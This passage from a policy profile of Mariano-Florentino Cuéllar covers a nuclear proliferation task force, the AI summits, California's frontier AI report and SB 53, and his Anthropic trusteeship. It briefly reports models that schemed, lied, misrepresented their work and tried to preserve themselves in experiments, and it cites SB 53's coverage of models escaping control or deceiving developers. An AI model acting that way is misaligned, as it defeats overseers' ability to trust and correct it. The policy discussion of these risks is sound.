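The order of discussion helped members agree. They first examined how nuclear risks were changing and what American interests were at stake. They then compared four broad policies, from permissive to strict, and turned to detailed recommendations only after settling on principles. People who disagree about Iran or South Korea can often accept the same general aim, which makes it harder for them to reject the measures that follow from it.

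### What the task force recommended

*Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), by the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security, concluded that Washington should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any country, "friend or foe". The task force thought three to five more states could plausibly seek the bomb within a decade. Apart from Iran, the most likely candidates were American allies and partners who had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them.

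Some American analysts and former officials argue that a few more nuclear-armed allies would be useful because they could deter Russia, China or North Korea at less cost to the United States. The task force rejected this argument because an ally may change its government or stop being an ally, and because trying to build a bomb could provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. If South Korea raced to build one, for example, China or North Korea might strike before the bomb was ready.

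The recommendations fell into five groups:

- **Allies:** Reassure them about American protection, help them build stronger conventional forces, and warn them privately what a nuclear program would cost them.
- **China and Russia:** Look for limited cooperation, such as a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.
- **Existing treaties:** Maintain the halt to nuclear testing, negotiate reductions in nuclear weapons, and support the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs.
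- **Nuclear exports:** Help American companies to compete with Russia in selling reactors and fuel, since suppliers can attach conditions against military use.
- **American capacity:** Pay for experts, intelligence and monitoring technology, and update sanctions laws. The harshest penalties now apply only after a nuclear test, although a country might build a weapon without testing it.

AI was a small part of the report. Members expected it to make weapons design easier for people with less expertise and to help inspectors sort through growing amounts of monitoring data. They asked the government to speed up its purchase of AI tools for detecting secret programs. They did not propose nuclear agreements as a model for governing AI.

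Members agreed unanimously on the central findings. They endorsed the report's general direction, though not necessarily every recommendation, and its table of contents lists no dissenting statements. This arrangement is common for such groups and lets people sign a document they only mostly agree with, but it hides who objected to what.

The group did not offer a detailed answer to one of the hardest questions, which was what the United States should do if an ally builds nuclear weapons anyway. An appendix sets out the considerations on each side. Punishing the ally could destroy the alliance, while tolerating the weapons would make it much harder to object when an enemy did the same. The question was bound to divide the members, because they all wanted to preserve alliances and prevent proliferation, and answering it would have forced them to rank the two.

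In their signed foreword, Cuéllar, Moniz and O'Sullivan endorsed Trump's aims of nuclear talks with Russia and China and a new deal with Iran, and quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying that he and the president hated nuclear proliferation. But they objected that the administration was undermining those aims by casting doubt on alliances and cutting the staff of agencies that deal with nuclear risks.

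They were writing for an administration that distrusted much of the foreign policy establishment, so it made sense to present their criticism as advice on reaching the president's own goals. Anthropic would need much the same approach in 2026. But Cuéllar was only one of three signatories, and four staff members drafted most of the report. The task force is good evidence that he can help lead former officials to a joint position, but it did not require him to get anything from officials in power.

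### Four summits on AI

Cuéllar also attended the first four of the international summits on AI that governments have held since 2023. Nidhi Singh, who works on technology policy at Carnegie India, interviewed him about all four for the April 2026 Carnegie India podcast episode *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). Carnegie's transcript is machine-made and may contain errors, so it is more reliable for Cuéllar's arguments than for his exact words.

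| Summit | Main subject | What it achieved, in Cuéllar's view |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain (2023) | Dangers of the most advanced models | Made AI a matter for world leaders |
| Seoul (2024) | Safety commitments by companies | Formally involved the companies that build AI |
| Paris (2025) | Investment and practical uses | Turned attention to what AI could do for people |
| New Delhi (2026) | Access, languages and public services | Brought in developing countries and a mass audience |

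Cuéllar recalled that at most a couple of hundred people attended the first meeting. They worried that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and hoped that it would speed up science. Half a million people came to the one in Delhi, where visitors talked about crop yields, government services and what AI would mean for their jobs and children.

Singh asked whether this was progress or a loss of focus. Cuéllar took a middle position. He called the change of direction in Paris predictable and reasonable, partly because European governments no longer wanted to be seen mainly as regulators. He also argued that a global discussion of AI's risks is impossible unless it includes the benefits poorer countries hope for. For someone with little chance of seeing a good doctor, an imperfect medical AI may be a large improvement.

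That is a sound argument for a broad agenda over several years, but a weaker one for a broad agenda at any single summit, because ministers meet for only a few days and discussing crop yields leaves less time to discuss weapons. More than 80 countries signed the Delhi declaration. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the one in Paris. A declaration can do little about the most capable models without the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

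### Promises without details

In Seoul, AI companies voluntarily committed to testing their most capable models before release and defining levels of risk they would not accept. Cuéllar thought they agreed partly out of self-interest, because people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. He also thought quick action by companies was a useful start, because governments often need years to write rules.

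He complained that the promises were too general. A company could say that it would test its models without saying which tests it would run or whether outsiders would take part. It could also leave unclear how much of the results it would publish, and which incidents it would report and to whom. A company could therefore keep its promises and still tell the public almost nothing. By the time of the interview, California and New York had laws requiring some transparency, and Cuéllar had co-led the working group that advised California.

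He then said that no international agreement yet ensured that developers would test every frontier model before release if it could substantially help a terrorist or criminal group with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. He added that countries had no framework for using AI in defense without a race to automate almost every part of warfare.

On the positive side, he cited the network of government institutes that evaluate AI, a United Nations scientific panel, and the safety plans that leading companies had adopted. He praised the American institute in particular. It had a new name and paid more attention to innovation and security, but it had kept its expertise despite fears that the Trump administration would dismantle it. He had also given the administration some credit in the nuclear report.

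Cuéllar was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon in the dispute that began partly over autonomous weapons. Singh listed several of Cuéllar's other posts when introducing him, but not the trusteeship. Cuéllar did not mention the dispute when he spoke about automated warfare, and his views on testing match his earlier work, so there is no sign that he was speaking for the company. Listeners should still have been told about the connection, especially because he said that leading AI companies were taking their responsibilities very seriously.

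Singh also asked who at the summits was hardest to get a straight answer from. Cuéllar, a former government official who would join Anthropic less than four months later, named former officials who had gone to work for companies. He said they were often thoughtful but had to find the overlap between what their employer wanted them to say, what interested them and what the public ought to know.

### Loss of control

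Cuéllar thought people still underestimated the danger that a very capable AI system might act in ways its makers neither predicted nor wanted. He pointed to models that had schemed, lied or misrepresented what they were doing. In controlled experiments, some had tried to preserve themselves or other AI systems. The concern follows naturally from his 2016 essay on software that might rewrite its own code, but by 2026 he could cite behavior that researchers had observed.

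He explained the idea by comparing AI to corporations. A corporation can make decisions that no single person in it would have made alone. Corporations have brought great economic benefits and also environmental disasters, and societies have long tried to align corporate behavior with the interests of people other than shareholders.

The comparison makes an abstract risk easier to grasp without assuming that AI must be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. But it may make the problem sound more manageable than it is. Corporations act through employees, whom a court can question and a prosecutor can charge, and they generally move at a human pace, which gives regulators time to respond. Authorities would have neither advantage with a fast AI system that hides its intentions.

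Cuéllar said that he worried more about AI moving too fast than about governments moving too slowly, but he did not want to slow the technology down, and he favored some regulation but not too much. These positions are compatible only if testing and oversight can improve quickly enough to keep up with AI. He hoped that the next summit, in Geneva, would encourage countries to share methods for detecting scheming by AI systems and judging the risk of losing control of them.

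### The nuclear comparison

Singh summarized critics of the summits as saying that nobody enforces the declarations, that companies can abandon their voluntary commitments, and that the events are mainly photo opportunities for politicians. Cuéllar conceded much of this but preferred a world with the summits to one without them. He argued that great international achievements had also needed years of meetings that seemed to accomplish little. His examples were the eradication of smallpox, the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the reduction in the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000.

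The nuclear example supports him on one important point, that bitter rivals can cooperate when both have something to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together from the late 1950s to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They helped create an inspection agency and then a treaty that now has more than 190 members. There were five nuclear powers in 1964, when American officials feared that many more would follow, and there are nine today. American cooperation with Moscow looked unlikely in the middle of the Cold War, as cooperation with China on AI may look now.

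The treaty also resembles what Cuéllar wanted from the AI summits. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. These benefits made restraint easier to accept. His case for discussing health care and farming in Delhi follows the same reasoning.

In other respects the two technologies are very different:

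- **Materials:** A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. A trained AI model is a computer file. The chips needed to train the largest models are easier to track, but once a developer publishes a model anyone can copy it.
- **Ownership:** Governments control nuclear weapons, so governments could negotiate about them. Private companies build the leading AI models, as the Seoul summit recognized.
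- **Demand:** Most countries do not want nuclear weapons, according to the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security. Most want more AI, and India, Brazil and others want a share in developing it.
- **Enforcement:** The nuclear treaty is binding, and inspectors and sanctions support it. The companies' commitments in Seoul were voluntary.

Even with those advantages, nuclear rules can fail. Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, without other countries considering it a clear breach of the treaty. After Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025, Iran expelled the inspectors. An agreement on AI would be at least as vulnerable, because a government or company could also refuse inspectors access to its data centers.

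Time is the biggest problem with Cuéllar's example. The world had some 36,000 nuclear weapons in 1964, so the total nearly doubled after Gilpatric's committee met and before the large reductions began. Diplomacy limited the spread of the bomb to new countries long before it limited the size of arsenals. The world survived that delay, but Cuéllar himself worries that AI is moving too fast. Smallpox and the ozone layer raise the same difficulty, since governments knew early on what they had to eliminate and could measure their progress. Those successes are a good reason to keep meeting, but they do not show how governments can act on AI in time.

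## California's frontier AI report and the law that followed, 2024 to 2026

Cuéllar influenced AI law most directly through a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up in September 2024. Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. The group published its final report in June 2025. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that adopted part of the group's advice.

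### The bill Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. It applied to models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, developers would have needed a safety plan, defenses against hackers and a way to shut the model down before training it. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

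An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the rules. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Technology companies lobbied intensely against it, partly because it would in practice have set a national standard when Congress had not, according to Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

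In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of how people used it. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

One of the first two objections is a reason to cover more models, and the other is a reason to leave many uses of the covered models alone. Both reflect the idea that a law should regulate according to risk instead of size. That is sensible in principle, but nobody had an agreed way to measure a model's risk, whereas a developer can calculate its size in advance.

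Newsom remained open to regulation, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener called the veto "a missed opportunity" in a California Senate press release, but looked forward to working with the governor's new group.

### Three leaders and their writers

Newsom asked three people to lead the group. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, where Cuéllar had served on the board. Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley. Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie, was the only lawyer of the three.

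The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), lists 23 contributors. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Ian Klaus, who ran Carnegie's Palo Alto office, and Jonathan Zittrain, who was at both Carnegie and Harvard, also contributed. Daniel Ho, Cuéllar's co-author on *Government by Algorithm*, was a senior adviser. All of them took part as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions.

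Cuéllar helped direct the report, and one of its two lead writers came from the institution he ran. The group did not disclose who wrote which part, so none of the recommendations can be identified as his.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments through a form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The draft's 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns that AI could cause catastrophes, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is skeptical of many such warnings. The group received more than 60 comments, and academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

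The main proposals survived, but the final version of 17 June differed from the draft in several ways:

- It had new evidence of danger. In May, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.
- It had more on how state rules fit with federal ones, and on the risk that courts would treat forced disclosure as a violation of free speech.
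- It discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.
- It placed more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that officials would not drown in reports.
- It argued more strongly against using computing power as the only test of which models to regulate.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

The group began with what Bengio and other scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless rules, but if they wait for proof, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to respond.

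The group answered that officials should count forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. The effects of a nuclear weapon, for example, can be predicted without watching one explode. The group also said the first rules should be ones that produce more evidence, such as duties to disclose test results and report accidents, because these are useful whether the danger proves large or small.

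This was a clever reply to Newsom's demand for evidence because it gave the state a reason to regulate immediately without settling how dangerous AI was. It also limited what the group could recommend, since a duty to report a danger does not oblige anyone to reduce it.

The group also advised officials to look at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools. A model adds little risk if it gives information about a poison that a search engine also gives, but it may add a lot if it guides a beginner through each step of making the poison.

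The historical comparisons covered three industries, including the internet. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were hard to remove. The group concluded that safety is easiest to build in at the start.

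Tobacco companies' own research showed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for publicity that cast doubt on the harm. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet, and weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. Oil companies accurately forecast global warming while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The group concluded from these two cases that governments should require companies to disclose what they know and should have outsiders check it.

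Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The group replied that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The commenters had a point, since much of the group's evidence of danger came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had chosen to publish. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop, especially if a competitor gains by disclosing less.

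A bigger weakness is the choice of cases, since the early warnings turned out to be right in all three industries. The group did not examine at similar length a feared technology that proved harmless, or one that early rules held back for no good reason. It did add short examples of rules that worked, such as the federal requirement for seat belts in new cars from 1968. Those examples show that regulation can be compatible with innovation, but they do not help an official tell a justified warning from a false alarm.

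### Disclosure and outside checks

The group wanted developers to reveal more about where they got their training data, how they managed risks, how they protected their models from theft, how they tested models before release, and how people used them afterward. It relied on an index Bommasani had helped create, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. On average, the developers earned only 31 percent of the available points for disclosing how they reduced risks, and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on society.

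Companies often object that disclosure exposes trade secrets or helps hackers. The group thought the industry was so secretive that it could disclose much more before either risk became serious. Companies had already written much of the material for their own use, and information their competitors already knew hardly needed protection as a trade secret.

Disclosure was not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it has found. Outside researchers are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff, and do not depend on it for their pay. But many companies' terms of service let them ban or even sue researchers who looked for flaws. The group therefore favored a legal "safe harbor" for people who test models in the public interest, like the protection some security researchers already have.

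Employees know things that documents and outside tests don't reveal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such dangers in good faith. It also suggested they weigh whether to cover contractors, which would improve accountability but impose some costs on companies.

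The group recommended a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, like those for aircraft incidents and bad reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report harm, and users could do so voluntarily. Officials would start with a short list of serious harms and expand it as they learned more. The group warned that even mandatory systems often receive few reports, and that staff to read them need funding.

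### Deciding which developers to cover

The group compared four ways of drawing the line:

| Possible test | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Revenue or number of employees | A small company can build a dangerous model |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Says little about risk, and goes out of date quickly |
| What the model can do | Score on a test of hacking skill | Experts do not agree on the tests |
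| Its effect on society | Number of users | Known only after release |

The group advised against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company that had built a highly capable model. It would accept computing power only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserved a closer look. It thought tests of a model's abilities and measures of its effects suited a safety law better, but were not yet reliable enough. Whatever the legislature chose, the group said, both the figures and the type of measure should be easy to change.

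Newsom had complained that SB 1047 regulated AI models by size instead of risk. After nine months his experts agreed, but they had no finished replacement test for legislators to copy.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener was already sponsoring SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing center for researchers. After the report came out, he added rules on transparency and incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

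The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

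Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and must then follow it. The law does not set the standard the framework has to meet. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives these deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new frontier model, with a summary of its risks if the developer is large | By the day of release |
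| Publish and justify an important change to the framework | 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Warn the authorities of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |

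A large developer that breaks these rules, lies about its risks or ignores its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. The maximum for one violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold.

### The report and the law compared

| Subject | What the working group advised | What the law does | Result |
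|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security practices | Disclose risks, safeguards and protection against theft | Requires large developers to publish all three | Adopted |
| Training data and effects on society | Disclose more about both | Requires neither | Left out |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage independent tests and protect the researchers who do them | Makes large developers disclose how far they used outsiders, but requires no audit and protects no researchers | Weakened |
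| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and covering contractors | Protects such reports, but only by employees who work on safety risks | Partly adopted |
| Incidents | Make developers report, let users report, and start narrowly | Does all of this | Adopted |
| Who is covered | Avoid general measures of company size, and use computing power only as a first filter | Uses computing power, then revenue | Mostly rejected |
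| Keeping up with technology | Make the thresholds easy to change | Has a state department recommend changes every year, which the legislature may ignore | Weakened |
| Federal rules | Avoid duplicate duties | Lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reporting | Adopted |

An earlier version of the bill was closer to the report. According to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it included yearly independent audits from 2030, protection for contractors, and public reports on the risks of models used inside the company. By September, legislators had removed the audits and the protection for contractors, and made the reports on internally used models confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee attributed the changes to an effort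 to satisfy opponents.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. The July version of the bill made any theft of a frontier model reportable, but the final law does so only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign spy service copies a company's model, the company may not have to report the theft to the state until someone is hurt. The group had wanted a narrow start, but it had also cited aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent crashes. The law does require a report if a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

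The use of revenue is easier to defend than the table suggests. The group accepted that a small-business exemption could make sense if the aim was to protect startups, which was one of the legislature's aims. But a company with little revenue could train a dangerous model and have to provide only a basic description of it and incident reports, the same flaw Newsom had criticized in SB 1047. The legislature admitted in the law that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to act again.

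### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety organizations supported it. Anthropic also supported the bill, and appointed Cuéllar to its oversight trust four months after Newsom signed it into law.

In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It praised SB 53 for applying the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that it already did most of what the bill required. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little while binding competitors that might otherwise save money by doing less. That gave Anthropic a self-interested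 reason to support the law, but it is also a good argument for it, because voluntary safety work is hard to sustain when rivals can skip it.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any fine, more time to investigate incidents, and no special whistleblower rules for a single industry. They also wanted the law to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that someone else has substantially changed.

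These three associations quoted the working group to argue against the bill. They quoted it fairly on company size, since the group had warned that a revenue test could miss dangerous models. They were less fair in claiming that the group had warned against reports like the quarterly summaries of internal risks. The passage they quoted was about publishing specific weaknesses that hackers could exploit, but the summaries are confidential. The group had written that companies could share sensitive information with a government at little risk if the government kept it secure.

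The committee made the strongest case that the bill was too weak in its analysis of the bill. It noted that the fines were much more lenient than those in SB 1047, and that the whistleblower rules no longer protected auditors or the outside experts who attack models to find flaws. It also warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the latest amendments, so the long list of supporters may partly reflect approval of a stronger bill.

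The Senate had passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. The final vote, on 13 September 2025, was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both of the bill's authors were Democrats.

### How much credit the report deserves

The legislature credited the working group in the law's introductory findings, which praise its "sound principles". The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a further finding that cites the group's report when discussing the growing abilities of AI models. Several findings repeat the report almost word for word. The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments" for transparency. The legislature copied that sentence but left out third-party evaluations.

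The Assembly committee named SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, as well as the report, as inspirations for the bill. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection and the public computing center. Large AI companies were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, and by September New York's legislature had passed a similar bill.

The group took no position on any bill. Its main contribution was to make a second attempt politically possible. Newsom could sign a law based on advice he had requested, Wiener could present the new bill as the experts' approach, and Anthropic could support it as an improvement on the first. Some transparency law might well have passed without the report, but Newsom would have found it harder to explain why he was signing one so soon after the veto. Cuéllar shares credit for the report's influence with Li, Chayes and the writers.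 The bargaining over audits, fines and contractors took place in the legislature, and no published account describes him taking part.

### Other states and Washington

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was still in force that December. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. It is too early to judge its results because the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The state's first advice on changing the thresholds is due the same year.

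Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York's legislature first passed a version that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law limits them to $1 million.

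Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, the point on which SB 53 departed most from the report. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators had wanted to give auditors until 2030 to prepare, but then dropped the requirement.

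The federal government has tried several times to restrict state AI laws. When the California Governor's Office (2025) released the working group's report, it accused President Trump of undermining state protections through the budget bill then before Congress. The Senate removed the bill's provision against state AI laws two weeks later. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directed at those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested every such federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. The order alone cannot do so, but federal lawyers can still ask a court to strike a law down.

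Congress has more power to override state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and SB 53 is largely such a law. In return, the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

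The working group had used tobacco as an example to warn against weak federal rules that override stronger state ones. The Obernolte-Trahan draft is harder to judge, because its audits are stricter than anything in SB 53, but for three years states would lose the power to respond to new dangers. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from Addicting Info. If Congress passes one that overrides state law, California's legislature will not need to repeal SB 53, which already provides that it gives way to federal law.

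## From Anthropic trustee to Anthropic executive, January to August 2026

Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, on 21 January 2026. He had left it by 4 August, when the company announced that it was hiring him. In the same period he finished his term at Carnegie, then started and gave up two jobs at Stanford.

### How the Trust works

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors and can replace a board that gives up profit for safety. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to take part of that power from them. The trustees hold a special class of shares, called Class T, that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). These shares have no economic value (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026), so they pay the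 trustees nothing when the company does well.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The board has seven seats. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who elected each director as of early October 2026:

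| Who elects | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind investors usually buy | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |

The Trust's directors have a majority only when all four of their seats, out of seven, are filled. With one vacant, they were tied with the other directors at three each, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. The Trust can therefore lose its advantage to him by being slow to replace a director.

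The Trust may also have the power to block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls the Trust opaque and reports that it has this power. Anthropic's announcements mention only electing directors and giving advice. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the agreement governing the Trust is not public. loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets other shareholders overrule the trustees, but presumed that the unpublished agreement allows a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust.

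### Cuéllar's half year as a trustee

Along with Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) announced the departures of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who had been trustees since the Trust began. Bahl runs Evidence Action, a charity that works on health in poor countries. Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, credited them with helping to build the Trust and to appoint two directors, Hastings and Jay Kreps.

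Shah explained the choice of Cuéllar by arguing that AI was changing the balance of power between countries and that governments were adopting it quickly, so the Trust needed people who understood both developments. Events around the appointment supported his argument. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause into Pentagon AI contracts 12 days before it, and within six weeks of it the president had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

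The Trust seems to have been small for most of Cuéllar's term, which could have given each member a lot of influence. Judging by the members Kahn lists and the dates they joined, the only other trustees until July were Shah and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defense research group in Washington.

Two of the Trust's decisions from these months are public, both of them appointments to Anthropic's board. The Trust chose Liddell, who had worked in Trump's White House, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan was appointed, Anthropic noted that the four directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. Cuéllar was a trustee when the Trust first used its full power to choose a majority of the board.

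On 9 July the Trust added Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic (2026) said he could help it anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question.

Neither announcement gives the trustees' individual votes, so Cuéllar's part in the two choices is unknown. The Trust's advice is even harder to trace. Cuéllar was a trustee during the Pentagon's ultimatum, both lawsuits and the export control directive, which involved the sort of major decisions trustees are supposed to advise on. Anthropic's publications about the Trust don't show whether the trustees supported the company's refusal to drop its two limits on military use, or whether the company asked them beforehand.

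### Two short-lived posts at Stanford

Judging by his public commitments, Cuéllar was not planning to join Anthropic when he decided to leave the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie announced on 15 January, in *Carnegie Board of Trustees to Appoint New President* (2026), that he would step down in July and return to Stanford to run two institutions.

One was the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which gives scholars time away from their universities to work on large questions about society. Cuéllar had chaired its board from 2016 to 2021 and helped lead the search that produced an earlier director, Sarah Soule. The other was the Knight-Hennessy Scholars program, which pays for graduate study at Stanford. He would succeed its founding leader, John Hennessy, one of his co-authors on the 2024 paper about AI's effects on people's lives.

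In Social Science Space's *‘Tino’ Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026), he spoke of his plans for the center, which included making democracy more resilient and keeping a divided world connected. Abby Smith Rumsey, who chairs the center's board, expected him to bring social scientists into the study of AI and bioengineering.

The center needed a director who would stay. Soule had left in June 2025, after less than two years, to lead Stanford's business school. Lara Tiedens, a social psychologist, had filled in for a year. Tiedens wrote to the center's supporters that she was handing over to its "new permanent director" with full confidence.

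Cuéllar took over in July. On 4 August, the day Anthropic announced his new job, Stanford's community learned he would leave both posts on 10 August. "This change comes as a surprise to all of us," Rumsey said in a statement quoted in Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). She mentioned his "very short tenure" but called him a close friend of the center and wished him well. He took leave from the law school instead of resigning, so he can return to teaching.

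The damage to the center was limited because Tiedens filled in again and became permanent director on 1 September, with a five-year term, according to CASBS (2026). Still, two institutions had organized a leadership change around Cuéllar for half a year and got less than six weeks of work from him. He had disappointed people who relied on him just as he took a job that depends on keeping officials' confidence. He most likely left so soon because Anthropic's offer came late, though neither side has given a date for it.

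### An overseer joins the company

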